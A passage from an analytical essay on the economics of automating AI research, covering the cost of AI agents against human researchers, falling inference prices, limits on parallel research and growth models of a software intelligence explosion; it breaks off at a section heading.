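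Mistakes can make the cost rise faster still. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of making a fatal mistake on each day of work. It then finishes half of one-day tasks, a quarter of two-day tasks and one in 256 eight-day tasks. If mistakes are found only at the end of an attempt, each successful eight-day task takes 256 attempts on average, or 2,048 days of agent work, compared with two days for a successful one-day task. The agent's cost per success therefore rises about a thousandfold between one-day and eight-day tasks, while a person's would rise eightfold.

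Frequent checking removes most of this increase. If someone can check the work at the end of each day and have the agent repeat only the bad days, the eight-day task takes about 16 days of agent work. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes gets a similar benefit. So the cost of long tasks depends heavily on whether bad work can be detected before the end. Software developers can often detect it by running a test suite, but a badly chosen research question may look fine until the final experiment. This is a reason to expect parity to come later for whole research projects than for the engineering inside them.

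### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The cost of a given capability also falls quickly. Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match each score. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 did better on those questions at 12 cents per million. The steepest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

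Newer models often write many more tokens to reach an answer, so the price per token alone doesn't show what the answer costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the price of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For a given score, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper attributes about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

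The result for software engineering, the benchmark closest to AI research, is the least certain. The central estimate, based on 13 data points, is a 4.7-fold annual fall, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of getting the best available score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the record-setting run costs ten times more than before. The first model able to replace a research team could therefore cost far too much to meet the comparable-cost threshold. If it cost 100 times as much as the team, a tenfold annual fall in its cost would make the two equal in two years.

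Other researchers find much slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These figures don't hold capability constant, since a mid-tier model today can do far more than one from two years ago. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts for this with a price index based on 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. It estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

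Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task has fallen, and has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The index applies token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, to all earlier months, so it can't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. All its intervals include both rising and falling prices. This is more a lack of evidence than evidence of stable prices, and it doesn't contradict the estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, which Zhu cites, that the cost of reaching a given level of task performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI used the 13-fold figure as its headline rate for the price of AI.

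Much of the disagreement comes from which models each study counts. Zhu measures prices across the whole market, including models that few well-informed buyers would choose, while Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues concentrate on the cheapest ways to reach a given score. The second approach is better for judging parity, because a company that wants to automate research would look for the cheapest model that can do the work. The choice of models doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because Zhu finds a slower fall even among the cheapest models in the data. The period also matters, since two months in 2025 account for half of the fall in Zhu's index, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

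The faster estimates may also overstate what a cheap model can do. Epoch AI itself warns that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and be more brittle elsewhere. Below some size, a model may be unable to be a capable agent no matter how it is trained. Research is long and varied work, so a small model that matches a large one on science questions could still be a poor substitute for it in research.

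### How long parity might last

Once a model reaches parity, the same trends determine how soon it becomes much cheaper than people. If researchers' pay stays the same and each rate continues, the token bill falls to a tenth after the following times.

| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Time to a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens at GPT-4's level in science | 40-fold | 7 to 8 months |
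| Emberson and Roodman, tasks | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, whole benchmarks | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Du, tokens by market tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | 3.7 to 5.1 years |
| Zhu, tokens across the market | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

The estimates for tasks and whole benchmarks are the closest to what a company would pay for, and they suggest a period of a year or a year and a half. That is probably the best single guess, but four or five years is quite possible. Nobody has measured the trend for research itself, the software engineering data are compatible with no fall at all, and prices may already be falling more slowly in 2026.

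The total cost falls more slowly than the token bill. In the worked example with a 50% success rate, a tenfold fall in token prices cuts the cost of a finished piece of work from $20,000 to $7,400. Human checking and supervision keep it above $6,000 however cheap tokens become. The effect is smaller for the team that spends $40 million on experiments. If a model costs $10 million to run, the same as the staff, the total is $50 million. If its running cost drops to $1 million, the total falls by only 18%, to $41 million. With experiments included, the model would still cost roughly as much as the team, although the labour had become ten times cheaper.

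## Why equal cost can still mean far more research

A natural objection to the comparable-cost threshold is that automation starts to matter only once it is much cheaper than people. A company that pays $1 million a year for a researcher gains nothing by spending the same amount on AI work with the same results. If it wanted more research, it could have hired more people already.

The objection holds for one-for-one replacement. But it depends on two doubtful assumptions: that a company can hire as many good researchers as it likes at the going rate, and that money spent on chips could just as easily go to salaries.

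### Hiring people and starting copies

The frontier AI companies together had around 10,000 employees in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, and not all of them were researchers. A company that wants 2,000 more researchers has to hire them from rivals or retrain people from other fields. Either way it will probably have to raise pay, and its existing staff will want the raise too. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and has to offer $1.2 million to attract 500 more. If everyone gets the new rate, the payroll rises from $1 billion to $1.8 billion, so each new hire adds $1.6 million. An automated researcher at $1 million would cost the same as one of the company's current researchers, but $600,000 less than adding another human.

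A well-funded company can hire quickly. Anthropic grew more than fivefold in under two years, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That count includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. The industry as a whole can't grow its experienced research staff that way, because the total stays the same when one company hires a researcher from another.

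The shortage is worst among the best researchers, because so few people are behind the biggest innovations. A model that can replace any of Google's capabilities teams can replace the best one. Google could then run the equivalent of many such teams, which it can't hire today at any salary.

New copies also need less preparation than new staff. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies can start with identical weights and background information, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education or onboarding. They also won't leave to start a competitor. If a training run fails, the company can take 500 copies off another project that afternoon and give them the logs, whereas people would need time to learn an unfamiliar system.

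Copies can also work through nights and weekends. At parity this gives no extra research per dollar, since the company pays for every token, but the results come sooner. If a task can't be split up and would take a person a full year, or about 2,000 working hours, a copy working at the same speed without a break would finish it in about 12 weeks.

### Computing budgets and payrolls

The case for a much larger research workforce also relies on how much companies spend on chips compared with people. The best public figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use.

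Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on computing as on its entire staff in the first half of 2026, and the ratio to its research payroll must be higher. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* gives personnel spending as $4.8 billion for the first nine months of the year and $1.711 billion for the latest quarter, which leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half. That quarter's spending works out at about $322,000 per employee, or $1.3 million a year, almost two-thirds of it in stock. A round figure of $1 million a year per researcher is therefore realistic and perhaps a little low.

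These accounts understate what the staff cost, because Anthropic hasn't yet recorded the expense of many share awards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the company would have recorded $2.9 billion of that expense immediately if it had gone public on 30 June. Even if all of that belonged to the first half of 2026, computing would still have cost about one and a half times as much as staff. Anthropic expects to record another $23.7 billion for the same kind of award, or roughly $11 billion a year if spread evenly over the company's stated average of 2.1 years. But computing costs are also about to jump. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will average $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity.

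A company might still move $2 billion from its computing budget to hiring researchers. If hiring were easy, it would keep doing so until another dollar of salary was worth no more than another dollar of chips, and automated researchers who cost the same as humans would then add little. This is the best version of the hiring objection. The case for a larger workforce therefore depends heavily on good researchers being scarce, and Meta's reported signing bonuses suggest that they are.

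Anthropic's contracts also require minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the chips, so it can't spend that money on salaries instead. But if it had a model that could do research, it could run that model on the chips. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and OpenAI's experience shows how quickly a company can reassign chips. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the chips allotted to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59%, and that about 85% of the freed chips went to other models. Those chips moved from one kind of training to another, so the episode is only indirect evidence about moving chips from training to running agents.

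### A company with 1,000 researchers

A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and a computing budget of $20 billion a year. That computing budget is close to Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026 and well below OpenAI's. The company keeps all its people and moves part of the computing budget to automated researchers. At cost parity, each $1 million adds one researcher-equivalent, which is enough AI work to match one person's output over the same period. If the price then falls fivefold, which could take a year or less on the faster price trends, each researcher-equivalent costs $200,000.

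| Share of computing budget moved | Money moved | Added at $1 million each | Total with human staff | Added at $200,000 each | Total with human staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 billion | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | $2 billion | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 50% | $10 billion | 10,000 | 11,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |

Even when AI researchers cost as much as human ones, moving a tenth of the budget to them triples the research workforce. After the price cut, $2 billion buys the company as many researchers as $10 billion would have before. This calculation leaves out the added researchers' experiments, which would compete with them for the same chips.

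Some researchers already use AI on this scale. In mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, so an outside customer would pay more for the heaviest users' agents than for the $1 million researcher in the example. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists an October finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. At that pace, the median user would reach $1 million a year in under three months, though growth that fast can't last long.

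None of this spending buys the equivalent of a human researcher yet. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, but that figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. People still chose the priorities and judged the results.

### Where "millions of researchers" comes from

Some estimates are far larger than any figure in the table. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one frontier developer's current computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level in AI research while costing about as much to run as today's systems do.

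The paper's supplement divides the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number that represents one researcher's day. OpenAI has enough inference compute for about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers.

The estimate of 20 million tokens for a day's work could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

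Chan and colleagues took the method from Epoch AI, which had estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity at 19 trillion tokens a day and converted a human workday into tokens in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make the capacity equivalent to about 80 million workers. The second used the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. A workday would then be 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the capacity would be equivalent to 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and gave a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

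An older method compares the chips' computing power with that of a human brain, and on Epoch AI's figures it gives only about 100,000 workers. So the estimate varies enormously depending on what counts as equal to a day of human work. Even the lowest estimate is ten times the combined staff of the frontier companies.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* also argues that, soon after full automation, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This isn't independent support, because Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

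The estimate of millions of researcher-equivalents is for a system much cheaper than one at cost parity. A million of them on a $20 billion budget would cost $20,000 each, one-fiftieth of the $1 million a person costs. At the central estimate of 20 million, each would cost $1,000. Token prices give a similar result. At $10 per million tokens, Epoch AI's price for GPT-5's output, the 500,000 tokens a researcher-equivalent uses each day cost $5, or less than $2,000 a year. At parity, a researcher-equivalent would cost $1 million a year, which buys 100 billion tokens, or about 274 million a day. OpenAI's 10 trillion daily tokens would then sustain about 36,500 researcher-equivalents instead of 20 million.

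Both figures are based on all of OpenAI's inference compute, including the chips that serve customers. If OpenAI used only a tenth of it for research, the central estimate would fall to 2 million, and the figure at parity to about 3,650. The true numbers could be even lower, because agents on long tasks keep more text in memory and so tend to use chips less efficiently.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an AI policy essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes an intermediate forecast that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. For the company in the example to run 200,000 researcher-equivalents on half its computing budget, each would have to cost $50,000, a twentieth of the parity price.

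It is hard to know whether the first model to reach the comparable-cost threshold would cost about as much as the researchers it replaces or far less. Where today's models succeed, they are usually cheap. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. If the main obstacle is ability, the model that replaces the team hardest to automate could be cheap from the start, and the company could go almost directly from needing its researchers to running a million copies. But Ord found that long tasks are disproportionately expensive for agents, so the first system able to handle whole research projects could cost as much as people or more. The company would then start with thousands or tens of thousands of copies and reach millions only after the price fell about 50-fold, which would take around two years on the trend Gundlach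 and colleagues measured.

### Why ten times the researchers don't make ten times the progress

A factory can make twice as many goods by doubling its workers, machines and materials and repeating the same work. Trammell explains that research is different because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

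Duplicated work can reduce the gain from adding researchers. Suppose there are 10,000 ideas worth testing and each researcher picks one at random. A thousand researchers will test about 952 different ideas, since a few will choose the same one. Ten thousand researchers will test about 6,321, which is only 6.6 times as many. If everyone works from a shared list, ten times as many researchers can test ten times as many ideas. But they will probably still gain less than ten times as much, because a sensible team of 1,000 would have started with the best ideas.

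Copies of one model may duplicate more work than people do, because they have the same blind spots and tend to prefer the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to train copies to differ from one another more than people do, but today's copies are much more alike.

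Coordination also gets harder as the number of researchers grows, because ten times as many researchers form about a hundred times as many pairs who might need to compare notes. AI copies can search one another's logs faster than people can, so automation may bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. Software that divides a project among agents, such as Anthropic's agent teams, also helps. But someone still has to decide which of 10,000 results matter and whether they still work when combined in one model.

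Work that has to happen in order also limits how much extra researchers can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 12 months, nine of them on work that the team can divide and three on a training run that has to finish before anyone can use its results. With ten times the researchers, the nine months shrink to about 27 days, but the project still takes 3.9 months. That is about three times as fast, and adding even more researchers could never make it more than four times as fast. A three-month wait is realistic, since Chan and colleagues note that such training runs can take three months or more.

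Trammell argues that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use productively. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however well they divided the work. Most economic models of research have no such limit. In these models, the rate of progress is usually proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, often written λ (lambda). If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

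Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, the average of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. Taken literally, this value means there is no penalty, because ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. The table below applies this value and three smaller, illustrative ones to the company with 1,000 researchers.

| λ | Pace with 3,000 researchers | Pace with 11,000 | Pace with 51,000 |
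|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 7.1 times |
| 0.75 | 2.3 times | 6.0 times | 19 times |
| 1.40 | 4.7 times | 29 times | 246 times |

The last row is hard to believe. A λ above 1 means that each researcher becomes more productive as the workforce grows, which could happen if people specialise more. But it conflicts with Chan and colleagues' own remark that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work. A likelier explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers during the years the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimate came from computing power. Ho and Whitfill also measured the number of researchers only roughly, by counting the distinct authors publishing in each area. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few per cent a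 year, which is poor evidence about what happens when a workforce grows elevenfold.

Chan and colleagues also offer a more intuitive argument. They suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if researchers worked at a tenth of the speed, so a great increase in researchers could speed it up substantially. This inference works if λ is the same at every workforce size. If λ is 0.5, for example, a tenfold cut in staff slows progress by a factor of about three, and a tenfold increase speeds it up by the same factor. But if there is a limit like Trammell's, a company already near it would lose a great deal by dismissing nine-tenths of its researchers and gain little by increasing their number tenfold.

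A λ below 1 therefore seems the safer assumption for a sudden increase, although nobody has measured it well. With a λ of 0.5, moving a tenth of the budget at parity would make the company's research about 1.7 times as fast, before counting the loss from having fewer chips for other work. Trammell calls the limit on parallel work an important question that researchers have barely studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. This could show at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how far better coordination software raises that size.

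## How automated research could feed on itself

A company that triples its research workforce can assign the new researchers to any problem. If they work on lowering the cost of running AI models, their results make automated researchers cheaper, and the company can then run more of them on the same budget, without hiring anyone or adding chips.

### One turn of the loop

In the earlier example, a company spends $2 billion on 2,000 researcher-equivalents at cost parity. Suppose they spend a year on inference efficiency and find a way to cut the computation for each piece of work by a fifth. The same chips can then run 2,500 researcher-equivalents, at $800,000 each. If those 2,500 find another saving of a fifth, the chips can run 3,125, at $640,000 each. In this software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, which lets the same hardware run more or better AI researchers, which then improve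 the software again.

A system that starts out costing about as much as human researchers may soon cost less. The price of a given capability is already falling quickly, and a model that can replace any of Google's capabilities teams can also replace the ones that make models cheaper to run. Human engineers don't become cheaper to employ when they invent a faster training method. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

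The loop can also produce better researchers instead of more of them. If training becomes more efficient, the company can use the same chips to train a more capable model. To measure both kinds of gain on one scale, Forethought counts a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. The conversion is uncertain because, as Chan and colleagues point out, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

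But the easiest improvements tend to come first. In the example, 2,500 researcher-equivalents look for the second saving, 25% more than looked for the first. If it takes the same amount of work, they find it in under ten months. If it takes 25% more work, they need a year, as before. If it takes 50% more work, they need more than 14 months, so progress slows even though the workforce has grown.

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call AI research automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost", a threshold close to Google DeepMind's. In their models, AI progress may not accelerate even after reaching this threshold, because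 ideas may become harder to find faster than the researchers improve.

### The growth model

Two equations describe this race between a growing workforce and harder problems. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI research that a given set of chips can support. Let I be cumulative research input, meaning all the research the field has ever done, counted in researcher-years. Both are set to 1 at the start. The first equation is

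S = I^r,

where r is the returns to research. Each time cumulative input doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, and if r is 0.5, it rises by about 41%.

The second equation gives the research input per year, written dI/dt:

dI/dt = c × S.

The constant c depends on the number of chips the researchers run on, which the model holds fixed. If efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers, who do twice as much research in a year.

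To double cumulative input from I to 2I, the researchers have to do as much work as the field has done in its whole history. The next doubling, from 2I to 4I, takes twice as much work again. But at each stage of that second doubling, efficiency is 2^r times what it was at the same stage of the first, so the work goes 2^r times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes

2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1−r)

times as long as the first, and the same factor applies to every later doubling. If r is exactly 1, the factor is 1 and growth is steadily exponential. If r is above 1, the factor is below 1, so each doubling is quicker than the last and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and growth slows down.

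Each doubling of cumulative input takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before if r is 0.7, the same time if r is 1, and about 0.87 times as long if r is 1.2. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in all three cases.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Growth in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | 39 months | 15 years | 128-fold |
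| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years | 4,096-fold |

The three cases look similar for about the first year, and noisy measurements would make them hard to tell apart. By the tenth doubling, the slowest case takes more than 20 times as long as the fastest. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months.

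Forethought counts doublings of software efficiency instead of input, which gives slightly different factors. With r at 0.7, one doubling of efficiency takes 1.43 doublings of input, and each doubling of efficiency takes 35% longer than the last.

### Fast progress that is slowing down

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. r determines whether the pace rises or falls, but the starting pace depends mostly on the initial size of the automated workforce. In one of Forethought's examples, software efficiency first doubles in a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times more efficient in a bit less than a year. Forethought considers that roughly comparable to the annual improvement of the best AI systems in 2025, which also came partly from more and better chips.

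In a more extreme example, the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. Software then doubles about 30 times in the first year, as much progress as five years at the 2025 rate. Under the growth model, half of those doublings happen in the first 12 weeks. This would count as an intelligence explosion even though progress slows throughout.

A company that had only just reached cost parity would start much more slowly, because it would have thousands of automated researchers, not millions. The value of r matters much more for such a company. If r is above 1, a modest start can still lead to very fast progress. If r is well below 1, the company speeds up once and then gradually slows down again, unless it buys more chips.

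### Where the penalty for parallel work enters

The second equation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful research. With a penalty for parallel work, expressed by the exponent λ, it becomes

dI/dt = c × S^λ.

Growth now accelerates only if λ multiplied by the exponent in the first equation is greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.2 and a λ of 0.5, the product is 0.6, so growth slows.

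Chan and colleagues define r as this product, including the penalty, and write it as λ/β, where β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Estimates that compare past growth in efficiency with past growth in the number of researchers also include whatever penalty applied to people. They need a second reduction for parallel work only if automated researchers duplicate more work than people did, as copies of one model well might.

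### Why the curve has to bend

Taken literally, the model implies that efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date if r is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He compares such a curve to exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well before the process levels off. An accelerating curve could likewise hold until AI had become many times more capable, and then fail.

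It must fail mainly because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. At some point no better program exists for them, and r is then zero however much research the company does. Forethought gives some reasons to think this point is far away. It estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, whereas the largest AI training runs already used close to 10^26 in early 2025. If the estimate is about right, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning, and human learning is probably not the most efficient possible.

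In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, a factor of ten trillion. They equate this to about four jumps in capability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Any such figure is largely a guess. The estimate in a related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain, then asking others to review the answers. When commenters objected, the author conceded that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the paper's simulations. A wider range would give more weight to both very dramatic explosions and small ones.

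The time it takes to go once round the loop, which Ord calls the "generation time", also limits growth. Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. If each generation of models takes three months to train, there can be only four a year. Even if each generation were ten times as good as the last, models would improve 10,000-fold a year, which is still finite. But training runs could get shorter. Forethought calculates that if the first takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months.

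Ord also finds a kind of growth that the usual equations leave out. Suppose successive doublings of efficiency take 12 months, then six, then four, then three, so that the nth doubling takes 1/n of a year. Growth is faster than exponential because the doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time still increases without limit, so there is no date by which efficiency would become infinite. Whether growth would follow this pattern or become infinite by some date depends on the exact form of the equation, and the data from AI research are nowhere near sufficient to determine that form.

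*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses separate quantities for how much a capability gain raises research productivity, how much harder improvement gets at the frontier, and how long a gain takes to lead to better research. An automated researcher might find an excellent method in an afternoon, for example, but the company might still take months to test it, train a new model with it and deploy that model. Only part of a potential gain may survive the development process.

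### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI company, so estimates of r come from research done by people. The basic method divides the number of times efficiency doubled over some period by the number of times cumulative research input doubled. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research input by the number of distinct authors publishing in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4. That would mean cumulative input doubled roughly every 12 to 13 months.

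Forethought's report, published in March 2025, combined this with Epoch AI's results for four other kinds of software. Those results are less relevant to language models, because three of the four kinds mostly don't use deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and for the fourth Epoch AI measured how much data a system needs instead of how much computing power. Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Their efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought advises taking that figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

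These figures leave out some kinds of progress. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains made after the main training stage, such as those from giving the model better tools, and Forethought thinks this could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again. With both adjustments, Forethought's best guess was an r of about 1 to 4, which it then lowered to 0.5 to 2 because researchers in a software-only explosion would have no new chips for experiments.

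Later estimates are similar. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden's paper on how quick and big an explosion would be. Chan and colleagues use work by Ho and Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | |
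| Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Linear programming (planning under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | |
| Forethought, all evidence, growing hardware | | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, all evidence, fixed hardware | | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three areas | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2 |

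Forethought gives a 30% to 60% probability that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware if people didn't step in to slow it. Davidson and colleagues say about 50%. These odds are reasonable even though most central estimates of r in the table are above 1, because most of the ranges extend well below 1 and several problems with the data make r look too high.

### Problems with the estimates

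There is very little data. Only one of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges lies entirely above 1, and the most relevant figure in Forethought's report comes from image recognition, a different kind of AI from the models that would do the research. Forethought's adjustments are also large enough to change the conclusion. Doubling r from 0.7 to 1.4 changes slowing growth into accelerating growth, and Forethought adjusts r upward twice, by up to a factor of two each time, and then downward by about a factor of two. Its final range therefore depends on judgement at least as much as on measurement.

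The estimates also assume that researchers were responsible for the progress, although computing power was growing at the same time. Suppose efficiency doubled 14 times while cumulative research input doubled ten times, which gives an r of 1.4. If half of those efficiency doublings were possible only because researchers had more and more chips, then r on fixed hardware is 0.7, and the loop slows down instead of speeding up.

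There is some direct evidence for this. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when a model is trained with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little. Researchers with much weaker chips might have tried it and seen no reason to continue. Forethought adds that each increase in computing power may have made a new set of discoveries easy. Automated researchers on fixed hardware would have to keep searching where others had already looked.

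The published estimates measure the efficiency of training, but the size of the automated workforce depends on the efficiency of running a trained model. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the two improved at nearly the same rate, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Nobody knows whether the returns to research in language models are also similar for training and running.

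Measuring research input by counting authors could bias the estimate of r in either direction. The count may leave out a neighbouring field that supplied many of the ideas. If that field grew faster than the one being counted, research input grew faster than the count did, and the true r is lower than the estimate. If it grew more slowly, the true r is higher.

Other omissions probably make r look too low. The estimates mostly cover the first stage of training, while much recent progress has come from later stages. They also don't account for how much more a smarter researcher can achieve than a larger number of ordinary ones. Ord similarly criticises the whole approach for modelling what he calls a "labour explosion", in which efficiency gains lead only to more copies of the AI. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

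The growth of computing power is probably the most serious of these problems, because it could account for a large part of measured progress and it affects every recent estimate. The evidence supports about as much as an r close to 1 on fixed hardware, with a wide margin on both sides. Companies could narrow that margin with their own records. Chan and colleagues call for data on how R&D spending is divided among people, experiments and running automated researchers, which would help separate the contribution of researchers from that of chips.

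### A test on present systems

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the loop is now, while people still do part of the work. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and estimate how much more productive AI research becomes when the best models gain one point. For progress to speed up without additional people, chips or other outside inputs, each point has to raise productivity by at least 15%. A smaller gain wouldn't make up for each new improvement being harder to find than the last.

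Cunningham and colleagues calculate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that research productivity has risen by around 9% a point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that compounds to about 2.4 times, but acceleration would require about four times, or 15% a point. So the loop already exists, but it isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They add that the gain per point has been rising lately, and they don't rule out its reaching 15% in the near future, but they say both their data and their model are very uncertain.

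This result is compatible with an r above 1. The 9% applies to a period when people still choose the questions and judge the results, so better AI speeds up only some of the steps. The estimates of r apply after full automation, when better AI would speed up all of them. Crossing the comparable-cost threshold could therefore greatly strengthen the loop, even if the model were only slightly better than the one before it.

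Cunningham and colleagues also consider that only narrow capabilities might accelerate. AI systems might improve rapidly at finding more efficient algorithms and passing AI research benchmarks, while improving at the usual pace at most other valuable work. The growth equations could then describe AI research accurately but predict poorly what happens outside it.

### Slower loops through chips

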